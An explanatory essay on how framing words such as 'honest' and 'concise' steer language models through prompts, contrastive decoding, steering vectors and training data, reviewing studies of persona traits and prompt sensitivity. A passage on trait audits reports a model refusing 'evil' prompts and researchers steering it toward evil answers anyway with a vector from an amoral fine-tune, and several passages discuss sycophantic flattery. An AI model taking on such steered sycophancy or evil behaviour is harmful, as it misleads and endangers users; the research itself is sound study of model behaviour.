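# Choosing framing words to steer language model behaviour by task

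## What framing words are and where they act on a model

A framing word is a word or short phrase that names a manner of behaving, such as "honest", "concise" or "cautious", in a prompt, the text given to a language model to continue. In "You are honest. What is the capital of France?" the framing word is "honest". Replacing it with "dishonest" changes how the model is told to answer but not the question. *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) uses this example to explain a way of training a model to be more or less honest, in which the honest prompt would lead to "Paris" and the dishonest one to "Berlin". Two prompts that differ only in the behaviour they name form a contrast pair.

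Most people encounter framing words as instructions. Researchers also use pairs of them to correct a model's predictions, to find a direction inside the model, and to produce training data. To understand those uses, a reader needs to know roughly how a language model turns a prompt into an answer.

### From a prompt to an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) splits the phrase "The capital of Germany is" into five tokens, one per word. The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities computed for each of its tokens, as Im and Li (2025) explain in *A Unified Understanding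 and Evaluation of Steering Methods*.

The model does not arrive at probabilities directly. It first gives every token a raw score, its logit, which can be any number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only the gaps between logits matter, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities where they were. Suppose the vocabulary held just three tokens, with these invented logits:

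| Next token | Logit after "honest" | Probability | Logit after "dishonest" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 4 | 72% | 3 | 27% |
| Berlin | 3 | 27% | 4 | 72% |
| Lyon | 0 | 1% | 0 | 1% |

Changing one word has moved two scores by one point each, and the likeliest answer has switched.

Between the tokens and the logits lies a stack of layers, which the model applies in order. At each position in the text the model keeps a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and every layer adds something to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step as

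h(layer) = h(previous layer) + attention + feed-forward

The attention part brings in information from earlier positions, and this is how a word near the start of a prompt can affect an answer after the end of it. The feed-forward part works on each position by itself. After the last layer, a large table of learned numbers converts the hidden state into logits. (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses the names "residual stream state" for the hidden state and "unembedding matrix" for the table; both are common in the technical literature.)

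Clark estimates that the two versions of the prompt share about 95 percent of their hidden states at the final token of the France question. If one version would continue with "Paris" and the other with "Berlin", the remainder should contain at least some of what determines the answer. Clark acknowledges that it may not contain all of it, because later tokens also draw on the states at earlier positions.

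Chat products usually place a system prompt, a block of text from the developer, before the user's message. "You are honest." could go in the system prompt and the question about France in the user's message. In *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024) write the probability of the next token as p(yₜ | s, x, y₍<t₎), where s is the system prompt, x the user's query and y₍<t₎ the answer so far. The system prompt therefore bears on every token of the answer.

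Unlike a prompt, fine-tuning changes the model itself. Developers take a model that has finished its main training and train it further on a smaller set of examples, adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) to make the example answers more probable. The effects can spread well beyond the examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to short maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters, then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on them. The fine-tuned model used Spanish and capital letters even on prompts unrelated to maths.

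Researchers then score the answers. A program can check for the word "Paris", but it can't so easily tell whether a summary is clear or a reply harmless, so researchers often give the answer and a scoring guide to another language model, called the judge model. Zhong and colleagues had ChatGPT judge whether replies were safe, and Im and Li had GPT-4 score how well free-form answers matched a target behaviour. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) contains a typical guide for news summaries, in which the judge gives separate marks from 0 to 5 for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness.

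Judge models are cheap and fast, but they have known faults. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) lists three from earlier research: judges favour their own writing, they favour long answers, and their preference depends on which answer comes first. The bias towards long answers is a problem when testing framing words, because a judge could mark down the shorter answers that "concise" produces even when they have lost nothing of value.

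### Four places where the words can act

The simplest use is to put one of the two words in the prompt as an instruction, which shifts the probabilities of the tokens that follow. Zhong and colleagues found that replacing some words in a system prompt could lower a model's safety scores considerably. The shift is not always in the direction the word suggests. Clark tested OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model, on everyday moral dilemmas and measured how far it leaned towards the answer that honesty favours. The score was 0.3 with no framing word and fell to −0.4 whether the instruction was to be honest or dishonest.

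Contrastive decoding uses both prompts at once: at each step it subtracts the next-token scores under the unwanted prompt from the scores under the wanted one. In the version that Zhong and colleagues propose, the calculation is

softmax[ logits(wanted prompt) − α × logits(unwanted prompt) ]

where α sets how strongly the second prompt counts. With the invented numbers for France and α at 0.5, "Paris" rises from 72 to 77 percent and "Berlin" drops from 27 to 17. "Lyon" climbs too, from 1 to 6 percent, although neither prompt favoured it. Subtraction penalises whatever the unwanted prompt makes likely, and a wrong answer that neither prompt makes likely can gain from that.

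Researchers can also subtract the hidden states of the two prompts and add the difference back into the model while it answers other questions. The difference is then a steering vector. A single pair gives a noisy one, so the usual practice is to average over many pairs:

v = (1/N) Σ (h₊ − h₋)

with h₊ the hidden state on the wanted side of a pair, h₋ the one on the unwanted side and N the number of pairs. The formula does not require framing words. In the pairs that Im and Li used, the question is the same and the answers differ, whereas Clark's pairs differ in a persona phrase and stop before any answer begins.

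Framing words can shape the answers a model learns from in training. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) gave a model two versions of the same conversation, one asking for a "harmless" reply and the other for a "harmful" one. They labelled the first reply as better without anyone reading either, and used many such pairs to train LLaMA-7B, a small open model. They also advise keeping the two prompts as similar as possible otherwise, so that the replies differ in little besides the intended quality.

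Requesting a behaviour in the training data can also make the model less likely to show it once the request is removed. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples written in capitalised Spanish, with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", then removed the prompt after training. The model answered in English but still often wrote in capitals. They explain that the prompt already accounts for the Spanish, so there is less pressure during training to change the model's general habits.

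These uses differ in how long the words are needed. An instruction must be in the prompt each time the model runs. Contrastive decoding runs the model on both prompts for every token. A steering vector needs the words only while researchers extract it, and after training on the data, the words can be left out of the prompt. Someone using the finished model may then be unable to see which words shaped it, so a poor choice is harder to notice and undo.

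A framing word such as "honest" could mean avoiding false statements, volunteering bad news or admitting ignorance, and the person writing the prompt may have only one of these in mind. "Truthful" or "candid" might have the same effect on a given model or a noticeably different one. Choosing well therefore requires comparing candidate words on the task itself, because a word that seems right to the prompt's writer may have little effect.

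### Framing words and task instructions

A task instruction specifies what to produce. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting techniques, calls this part of a prompt the directive, describes it as the prompt's core intent, and treats style instructions and roles as separate components. In one of its examples, "Write a clear and curt paragraph about llamas," the task is to write a paragraph about llamas, and "clear" and "curt" are framing words. *PromptPrism* (2025), a classification of the parts of prompts, makes finer distinctions within the wording that shapes a response, with separate entries for guidelines not tied to a particular task, for the persona a model should assume, and for style and tone.

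A rough test for a framing word is to swap it for its opposite and see whether the task stays the same. "Write a muddled and long-winded paragraph about llamas" is still a request for a paragraph about llamas, but replacing "paragraph" with "limerick" changes the task. Because framing words can be swapped without changing the task, they fit easily into a template, which is a fixed sentence with a gap in it. For example, the gap in "You are ___. What is the capital of France?" can be filled with "honest", "dishonest" or "cautious" without any other change.

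The distinction between framing words and output requirements is sometimes unclear. "In under 100 words" sets a limit that a program can check, while "concise" leaves the writer to decide what is short enough, and many prompts contain both. "You always speak in Spanish" describes a habit but also sets the language of the output. Such cases matter when reading the evidence, because the results of an experiment on word limits apply only partly to the word "concise".

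### Why the best word can differ by task

A writer can safely leave different things out of a summary and a mathematical proof, although "concise" sounds like praise for both.

*FocusMed* (2025), on summarising patients' medical questions, defines a concise summary as one that covers all the essential information in as few words as possible. The scoring guide in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* gives full marks for conciseness to a summary with little redundancy and no filler, and a mark of only 1 to an extremely long or extremely short one. By these definitions, asking for a "concise" summary nearly restates the task, because a summary is already meant to leave things out.

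Removing a length limit does not necessarily improve a summary. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) compared a prompt for a "concise summary" of under 100 words with one that set no limit and asked for a summary suited to a service desk. Averaged over five models on one dataset, the prompt without a limit did worse on both measures (0.275 against 0.358, and 8.86 against 8.99). The second gap is small, and the prompts also differ in purpose and intended reader, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the word "concise".

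A proof must include every step that the reader cannot easily supply. The human graders of *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of proofs written by language models, had instructions to fail a solution if it called a step trivial when it was not immediately obvious why, or if it left out heavy algebra, even if it outlined the method.

Petrov and colleagues tested how requests for brevity affect models' accuracy on 382 competition problems, accepting a solution only if the final answer was right and the argument complete. Across 11 models, a mild request lowered the median accuracy by 5.5 percentage points and a strong one by 10.9. The worst-affected model lost 31.7 points under the strong request. The models were skipping critical steps or asserting them without proof.

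Petrov and colleagues had another model shorten each proof as far as possible without changing its logic, and found that the ordinary proofs of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were 3.5 times as long as they needed to be. When asked to be brief, though, the models often removed parts of the argument too. Petrov and colleagues also point out that the right amount of detail depends on the reader, since an expert can fill the gaps in a compressed proof but a student may not be able to follow it.

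Brevity does not always reduce accuracy on mathematics. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) limited answers to under 50 words on mathematical problems and to 10 words on reading comprehension. The large models' accuracy rose by 26.3 points overall. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they went from 13.1 points behind the small models to 7.7 points ahead. On reading comprehension they fell slightly further behind, from 23.5 to 24.3 points. Hakim scored only the final answer, so a missing step did not lower the score unless it led to a wrong result. The 115 problems were chosen because large models had done worse than small ones on them under ordinary prompts, which left room for almost any change of prompt to help. The gain therefore probably overstates what a word limit would do on an ordinary set of questions.

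Even for a single kind of task, different ways of asking a model to be concise have different effects. *CRISP* (2026) trains a model to reason more briefly by having it learn from its own behaviour under a conciseness instruction, and compares five wordings of that instruction on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The default reads "Solve concisely and correctly; prioritize a correct answer over brevity." Dropping the caveat about difficulty nearly doubled the reduction in tokens on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, to 57.4 percent, and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. On AIME 2024, a harder competition, the same wording reduced tokens by 36.5 percent and accuracy by 2.7 points. The more prescriptive wordings shortened the reasoning further but lowered accuracy more, and none of the five was best for both brevity and accuracy.

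## How words name the desired and undesired behaviour

Each end of a contrast pair is a pole. "Honest" might name the desired pole, the behaviour the prompt's writer wants, and "dishonest" the undesired pole. The second word matters as much as the first because contrastive decoding and steering vectors both work from the difference between two prompts. Whatever the prompts share largely cancels out, including any part of the meaning of "honest" that "dishonest" does not negate.

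### One word, four opposites

Suppose a writer asks a chatbot, "Is the first chapter of my novel ready to send to agents?", and the chapter has a slow opening. These invented replies show what a model might produce under five system prompts:

| Trait word in the prompt | Reply |
|---|---|
| honest | Not yet. The first four pages are backstory, and an agent may stop there. |
| dishonest | Yes. Several agents are looking for exactly this kind of opening. |
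| none | It's a promising start! You could tighten the opening before you send it. |
| sycophantic | It's superb. Send it today. |
| evasive | Readiness means different things to different agents. |

Compared with a "dishonest" reply, the honest reply stands out for being true. This contrast counts against flattery and also against other untruths, such as falsely telling the writer that the chapter is hopeless. It corrects little in the reply without a trait word, because that reply contains nothing clearly false.

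When a trait word is contrasted with no trait word at all, the change is away from the model's default behaviour. For the novelist, that means getting the bad news first and in plain terms. Defaults vary between models, so "honest" could change one model a lot and another hardly at all. Adding an instruction also changes things unrelated to honesty, such as the prompt's length. In *The Assistant Axis*, a study of how models represent different characters, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared role-playing with ordinary behaviour, which they sampled partly with no system prompt and partly with four bland ones, such as "Respond as yourself".

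Using "sycophantic" as the opposite steers the model towards agreeing less with the user. This suits the novelist whose chapter opens slowly, but if the chapter were superb, the model might start finding faults that aren't there. Using "evasive" as the opposite steers the model towards giving a definite answer, which could still be "Send it today" despite the slow opening.

Researchers' definitions vary in the same way. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) audited 53 traits in two open models and described the high and low ends of each trait. Some form of honesty appears in at least three of these descriptions. The low end of "trustworthiness" is confident misinformation or manipulation. The low end of "sycophantic" is keeping to accurate positions and disagreeing respectfully, and the low end of "hallucinating" (making up facts or sources) is admitting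 uncertainty and declining to answer when the evidence is thin. A model could do well on the hallucination scale and badly on the sycophancy scale, for instance by becoming uncertain about a fact as soon as the user disputes it.

### Several senses, loaded words and uneven opposites

Some trait words mean different things in different settings. "Adaptable" appears twice in Zeng and colleagues' list. For a primary school tutor, it means adjusting the pace and explanation to the child, and for an AI agent, it means changing the plan when conditions change. "Openness" means curiosity and imagination in personality psychology, but someone who tells a model to "be open" may want it to be frank.

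Trait words also carry approval or blame. In the audit, "loquacious" means giving long answers with many details and examples, and its low end is "concise". A person who wanted those details would call the same answers thorough. Contrasting "concise" with "loquacious" treats length as a fault, which would be a mistake for the mathematical proofs discussed earlier. Sometimes both ends sound good, as with "optimistic", whose low end is realistic or aware of risk.

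Two words that look like opposites may not be opposite ends of one scale. The audit's traits for clinical conversation include a "directive stance" (giving advice and action steps) and an "exploratory stance" (asking open questions and looking for patterns). The low end of the exploratory stance is shallow questioning and hasty conclusions, which is a poor way of being directive. The low end of the directive stance is keeping solutions tentative, which a clinician can do without exploring anything. Contrasting "exploratory" with "directive" would therefore compare good listening with good advice, rather than with the bad listening at the low end of the audit's exploratory scale.

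### From a trait name to a set of prompts

Persona vectors are steering vectors for character traits. To build one, researchers have a language model write several pairs of prompts for the trait, then average over the pairs. Lu and colleagues print the full template they used to generate the prompts.

The template takes a trait name and a short description, and prompts the model to write five pairs of instructions that should cover different aspects of the trait. In each pair, one instruction is to show the trait and the other is to avoid it and show the opposing behaviour. The model then writes 40 questions that might bring out the trait without asking for it, since a question that asked for rudeness would get rude answers under either instruction. Finally, it writes a scoring guide for a judge model, which rates each answer from 0 (no sign of the trait) to 100 (strong) or marks it as a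 refusal.

In the template's worked example for "impolite", the encouraging instruction is to be "impolite or harsh" without softening the language, and the discouraging one is to be polite and respectful, "even when expressing your true opinion". The first also introduces harshness and the second sincerity, so a vector from this pair alone might mix manners with candour. Yang and colleagues advise keeping the two prompts as similar as possible, which would rule out this pair. The template instead relies on variety across five pairs. If each pair brings in a different stray quality, averaging should dilute these qualities, but not one that all five share.

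Zeng and colleagues used much the same procedure. In the system message, they first state what kind of assistant the model is and then give the instruction, so the bare trait word can appear alongside the longer text. They also required each question to make sense on its own, with words like "this" and "it" replaced by the thing they refer to, and the questions to vary in length. For the teaching traits, the questions are ones a child might ask, such as whether 30 is bigger than 13.

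With only the word "adaptable", the model writing the prompts has to choose which sense to use and what the opposite is. The description specifies the sense, and also the opposite if it covers the low end of the trait. But it can bring in unrelated qualities. The audit describes an uncharismatic reply as "accurate but less motivating", so prompts written from that description might make charismatic answers less accurate, although charisma doesn't require inaccuracy. These points come from reading the descriptions, and measuring the effect would require comparing prompts written with and without them.

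Longer descriptions do not always bring a trait out better. For each of 16 traits, Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *SAC*, used a language model to help write a vivid portrait of a person high in that trait. They placed the portrait at the start of a prompt and gave three commercial models a 163-item personality questionnaire. The portraits were supposed to raise the scores, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lower with them than without them on 11 of the 16 traits, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 10 and GPT-4o on 3. Claude's score for warmth fell from 4.9 to 2.3 on a five-point scale. Chittem and colleagues conclude that a method developed for five broad traits does not carry over to 16 narrow ones. A fault in the prompts or the scoring could also explain the large fall in warmth.

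### Trait words from psychology

Psychologists have collected trait words for decades, on the theory that people coin words for the differences between them that matter most. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) built prompts from one such collection, Lewis Goldberg's 70 pairs of opposite adjectives. The pairs mark the low and high ends of the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. A specialist in psychological testing filled gaps in the list, bringing the total to 104.

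| Trait | Low word | High word |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | silent | talkative |
| Agreeableness | unaltruistic | altruistic |
| Conscientiousness | lazy | hardworking |
| Neuroticism | easygoing | anxious |
| Openness | uninquisitive | curious |

The low words oppose the high words in different ways. "Unaltruistic" only negates the high word, so it covers indifferent people as well as selfish ones. "Lazy" describes a fault of its own. "Easygoing" is the opposite of "anxious" in this table but could equally be the opposite of "strict". "Silent" makes sense for a person at a party, but a chatbot that answers a question can't be silent, so a model has to interpret it as something like "terse".

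Serapio-García and colleagues set the strength of a trait by putting qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" in front of the adjectives, which gave them up to nine levels per trait. A scale for extraversion could run from "extremely silent" through a midpoint to "extremely talkative". They measured the effect with a 300-item questionnaire. In 11 of the 12 models they tested, the order of the scores closely matched the order of the levels, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match. Scores at the lowest and highest settings were clearly separated only in the larger models. Scores for traits the prompt did not mention stayed fairly steady, though conscientiousness and neuroticism drifted more than the others.

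The test favours these words because the researchers matched the adjectives to the traits that the questionnaire measures, so a model could score well by linking "talkative" with statements about talking a lot. But they also found that the settings changed how models wrote social media posts, which is closer to ordinary use.

In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) argue that methods built on trait adjectives treat a trait as either present or absent, while real personalities vary by degree. To score traits on a scale, they had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. They then looked for the direction in the model's hidden states that best predicted each trait's score.

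Frising and Balcells's results support the adjectives more than the objection suggests. The directions learned from graded scores cleanly separated adjectives for one end of each trait from adjectives for the other, so the words and the scores seem to capture much the same thing. The graded scores also did not lead to smooth control. When the model had to choose five statements about itself from a list of ten, steering changed its choices in uneven jumps. Steering had little influence in open-ended writing or when the prompt already contained a character description.

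The objection applies most strongly to a bare pair such as "silent" and "talkative", which gives no degrees. Qualifiers add some gradation, and Chittem and colleagues add more by assigning particular adjectives to each of five levels of a trait. They also define a trait's strength by factors such as how often it appears and how easily it is triggered. They report that this method controlled traits more consistently than an on/off instruction, and that changing one trait also shifted related ones.

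### Which trait words overlap

If changing one trait moves its neighbours, it helps to know in advance which words are neighbours. Lu and colleagues listed 240 traits with help from Claude Sonnet 4 and generated prompts for each with the template described above. They then computed a vector for every trait whose prompts passed a score filter in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

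They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors differs most. Two words at the same end of a component share that part of their meaning as far as the model is concerned. Four components accounted for 70 percent of the variation between the trait vectors in Gemma and Qwen, and seven did so in Llama. The 240 words therefore name far fewer than 240 separate behaviours. Some of the words that lie closest to the ends of the first three components are:

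| Component | Model | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Gemma, Qwen | calm, methodical, conscientious | edgy, mercurial |
| First | Llama | diplomatic, supportive, earnest | flippant, petty, bitter |
| Second | Gemma | literal, efficient, concise | curious, generous, exploratory |
| Second | Qwen | literal, grounded, understated | eloquent, metaphorical, artistic |
| Third | Qwen, Llama | empathetic, forgiving | specialized, erudite |

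The first component matters most for choosing words. Lu and colleagues interpret it as separating traits that people expect of an AI assistant from traits that developers discourage. A contrast between a word of praise and a word of blame is likely to run partly along this component, whatever else the words mean. In Llama, for example, contrasting "earnest" with "flippant" might make the model more like a well-behaved assistant in general as well as more sincere. Contrasting "earnest" with "diplomatic" should avoid much of that general effect, because both words are at the approved end, and it is closer to the choice between candour and tact in the novelist's question.

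In Gemma's second component, "concise" lies at the same end as "literal" and "closure-seeking", opposite "curious", "generous" and "exploratory". Steering Gemma towards "concise" might therefore make it somewhat less curious. That would hardly matter in a summary but could spoil a brainstorm. In Qwen and Llama, the second component instead runs from analytical to intuitive traits, and "concise" is not among the words nearest either end.

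Two words can share a component and still differ in other ways, since these few components leave about 30 percent of the variation unexplained. The components' labels are also the researchers' interpretation of the word lists. The list of traits may be incomplete, because a language model helped write it and may have missed some.

### Which traits models express and which they resist

A clear, distinct word still makes a poor pole if the model always behaves that way or never will. Zeng and colleagues tested for this in two fairly small open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They made a vector for each of their 53 traits and added it to the model's hidden states at strengths from 0 to 2.5. A judge model scored how strongly the answers showed the trait, from 0 to 100.

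A trait counts as natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points at full steering strength. A steerable trait started below 70 and gained at least 10 points. A trait is intractable if it started below 70 and its score hardly changed, or if the model would not produce the examples needed to make a vector.

| Setting | Traits | Qwen3-8B: natural / steerable / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural / steerable / intractable |
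|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical conversation | 17 | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| General style and character | 19 | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 (and "evil") |
| Primary teaching | 8 | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Work as an agent | 9 | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

A developer would want most of the natural traits, such as empathy, trustworthiness and patience. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked seven of the 17 clinical traits as desirable, including all six natural ones. Exaggerated or unwelcome traits responded most to steering. In Qwen3-8B, "hyperbolic" gained 42 points, "impolite" 41 and "hallucinating" 39. In gpt-oss-20b, "hyperbolic" gained 46 and "sycophantic" 33.

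Part of this pattern follows from the scale. A trait that starts at 90 can't gain more than 10 points, so it counts as natural however well its vector works. One of the two models tested, gpt-oss-20b, was also the judge. Zeng and colleagues did not systematically steer away from traits, so the audit measures how easily a model becomes more sycophantic but not how easily it becomes less sycophantic.

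Even so, the results are useful for choosing a word for the undesired behaviour. If a model is already trustworthy by default, its answers when prompted with "trustworthy" will look much like its ordinary answers, and most of the contrast will come from the other word. That word should name the fault the model shows on the task. For a chatbot that flatters novelists, "sycophantic" is a better choice than "untrustworthy", which could lead to invented facts or manipulation instead of flattery.

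The undesired word must also be one that the model will act on. When "evil" appeared in the system prompt, gpt-oss-20b refused to produce examples, so there was nothing to contrast with the good behaviour. Zeng and colleagues could still steer the model towards evil answers by adding an "evil" vector made from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to be amoral. At the most effective setting, the answers averaged 62 out of 100 for evil, though scores varied widely between answers. For most purposes a narrower word would be simpler, as the same model readily produced sycophantic answers.

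Using two undesired words together may weaken the contrast instead of strengthening it. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with two vectors at once, for all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits. In 40 of the pairs, including "evil" with "sarcastic" and "angry" with "evil", both traits came out more than 20 points weaker than they had alone. Both traits were steerable in every one of these pairs. Similarity between the words did not prevent the weakening, since the vectors in these pairs were, on average, more alike than those in pairs that combined well. Two adjectives in a prompt may not interfere in the way that two vectors at full strength do, but a prompt's writer should test a phrase like "angry and sarcastic" against each word separately before relying on it.

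## How wording changes the effect of an instruction

If a writer changes only the framing word in a plain instruction, such as "candid" in "Be candid", any change in the answer comes from that word.

Rewording an instruction can change what it asks for, as when "candid" replaces "tactful". It can also change how well the model carries out the same request. Researchers have mostly measured this second effect because it allows a clean test. If two prompts ask for the same thing, a model that understood both perfectly should do equally well on both.

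### How a rewording reaches the answer

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, explain the effect with some elementary calculus. They treat the model as a function that takes in a hidden state and gives out the log-probability of the next token, which is the logarithm of its probability. A rewording moves the hidden state from h₀ to h₁. If the move is small, its effect is roughly

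log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

Here y is the next token, for instance "Paris", and g is the gradient, which lists how fast the log-probability rises as each number in the hidden state increases. The dot means multiplying matching entries of the two lists and adding the results.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers and the gradient of the log-probability of "Paris" were (0.3, 0.4). One rewording moves the state by (0.6, 0.8) and another by (0.8, −0.6), both a distance of 1. The first raises the log-probability by 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5, which makes "Paris" about 1.65 times as likely. The second changes it by 0.24 − 0.24 = 0. A synonym can therefore change the hidden state a lot without changing the answer, if it moves the state in a direction that doesn't affect that answer.

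Liu and Chu use the formula to calculate an upper limit on the change a rewording can cause. The limit is the length of the gradient times the length of the move, which is 0.5 for both rewordings in this example. They measured the two lengths in 11 small models of up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates for multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the hidden states of two prompts grew from almost nothing in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank across the layers, but the limit still rose. They contrast this with an image classifier, whose layers mostly moved pictures of the same class closer together. Within each family, models with a higher average limit varied more across templates in which questions they answered correctly. A high limit allows a large change but doesn't guarantee one, as the second rewording in the example shows.

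The formula has two main restrictions. It keeps only the linear part of the effect, which is safe only when the two hidden states are close together, and Liu and Chu acknowledge that this may introduce errors. It also covers only the next token. A candid reply to a novelist might take 200 tokens, and a small difference in the first few changes the context for all the later ones.

To test whether the move in the hidden state matters, Liu and Chu removed it. They ran a model on one version of a prompt, stopped at a chosen layer, replaced the hidden state with the one from the other version and let the remaining layers finish. They then compared the result with an ordinary run on that other version. For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the results were:

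| Where the hidden state was replaced | Average gap in log-probability | Roughly equal to a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.49 | 12 |
| A quarter of the way up | 1.66 | 5 |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 3 |
| Three quarters of the way up | 0.73 | 2 |

The gap shrank in the same order in all 11 models and on all four sets of questions. This is good evidence that differences in wording act through the hidden state, although they could not act any other way in a model of this kind. The result does not test whether the formula predicts the right size of change. The remaining gap probably comes from earlier positions in the text, where the two prompts still differ and which the later layers can still read.

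The 12 templates also differ in more than their choice of synonyms. Some end with "Answer:", after which a letter is the natural next token, and others stop after the last answer option. Only three describe the model as a helpful or resourceful assistant. Part of the factor of 12 is therefore probably due to layout, and swapping one framing word for another could have a much smaller effect.

Liu and Chu also compared different kinds of small edits. Typing errors usually changed the hidden state most, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then synonyms. A misspelling breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens, so anyone comparing framing words should check the spelling first.

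### Synonyms, paraphrases and sentence structure

An early large experiment found few rewordings that helped everywhere. In *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) used a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rewrite prompts for 120 tasks in 26 ways each. Some rewrites changed the vocabulary, some the sentence structure and some the form of words, such as turning "should" into "must". They ran the prompts on five open models of the time.

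Changing an instruction's vocabulary raised scores by a median of 1.26 percent, and changing its sentence structure raised them by 1.19 percent. Some individual effects were much larger, in both directions. On summarisation, changing the form of words raised the score of Command R+, a large model, by 23.6 percent and lowered that of the much smaller LLaMA 3 8B by 16.4 percent. The potential gain from rewording was largest for writing titles, while the potential loss was among the largest for sentiment analysis.

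Choosing the best rewrite for every task would have raised LLaMA 3 8B's scores by 21.1 percent, enough to pass the 70B version of the same model. However, choosing rewrites after seeing the scores exaggerates the gain, and automatic prompt search carries the same risk. Some of the successful rewrites also added information. One changed "Determine how people feel about this text" to an instruction to decide whether the sentiment was positive, negative or neutral, so the model no longer had to guess the permitted answers.

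Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, separated the choice of words from the structure of sentences. They had Llama 3.3 70B replace words with synonyms in one copy of three benchmarks. In another copy they kept the words and changed the grammar, for example from active to passive. They then tested 23 models on the originals and both copies. The average falls in score were:

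| Benchmark | After synonyms | After changes of structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions, % correct) | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD (finding answers in a passage, overlap score out of 100) | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA (clinical cases, marked out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on familiar words than on grammar, but one of their examples suggests a less general explanation. The correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow is "Hierarchy of needs", which the synonym version changes to "Ladder of necessities". A student could also miss this answer, because it is no longer the name of the theory. The structural changes kept every technical term, and this alone might account for some of the difference between the columns.

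The loss of technical terms might also explain why synonyms lowered the scores of larger models more than those of smaller ones on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. Replacing a term such as "Hierarchy of needs" can hurt a model that has learned the term, but not one whose answers are mostly guesses. The smallest model, with 270 million parameters, scored 13.3 percent on the original questions and 0.3 points higher on the versions with synonyms. On the other two benchmarks, larger models tended to lose less.

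The models' ranking on MMLU barely changed, because most of their scores fell by similar amounts. The rankings on the other two benchmarks changed more. For instance, GPT-4.1 Nano dropped from eighth place to twelfth after the synonym changes to SQuAD. Someone choosing between models with close scores could therefore pick a different one if the wording changed.

These synonyms replaced words in the questions, passages and answer options, not in an instruction about how to behave, so changing "concise" to "succinct" in an instruction would not necessarily cause the same 7.72-point fall. The result still suggests caution about unusual framing words, since a rare synonym may lack the associations that a common one acquired in training.

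### Do better prompts give steadier results?

In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) claim that, in a collection of 132,000 prompts, those that score best are also the least affected by small changes of wording. They started with 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, creative writing and mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote ten variants of each: two paraphrases, two with irrelevant background, two in a different style, two that were vaguer and two with typing errors. Qwen-plus answered all 11 versions, and Grok-4-fast scored the answers from 1 to 100.

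For each instruction, Xie and colleagues calculated the average of the 11 scores and their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. The line that best fitted all 12,000 instructions was

average = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation

This line predicts an average score of about 83 for an instruction whose scores have a standard deviation of 10, and about 72 for one with a standard deviation of 20. It accounts for 70 percent of the variation in the averages. Xie and colleagues call this relationship a scaling law and conclude that robustness and good performance both come from the wording of the prompt.

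The data do not support that conclusion. Each point on the graph is a different instruction, so the line compares different tasks rather than different wordings of the same task. A model may answer an easy question well in all 11 versions and a hard one well in only a few, which would produce the same pattern regardless of how the prompts were worded.

The average score and the standard deviation are also linked arithmetically. If all 11 versions of an instruction score 90, and a single bad answer then lowers one version's score to 20, the average drops to 84 and the standard deviation rises from 0 to 20. If an instruction averages 98 out of 100, its scores can't vary much.

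The scoring probably added to the spread. Xie and colleagues showed the judge model the original instruction with all 11 answers, and told it to use the whole scale and to give different scores to answers that differed only slightly. An answer that faithfully followed a vaguer variant could lose marks for not doing what the original specified.

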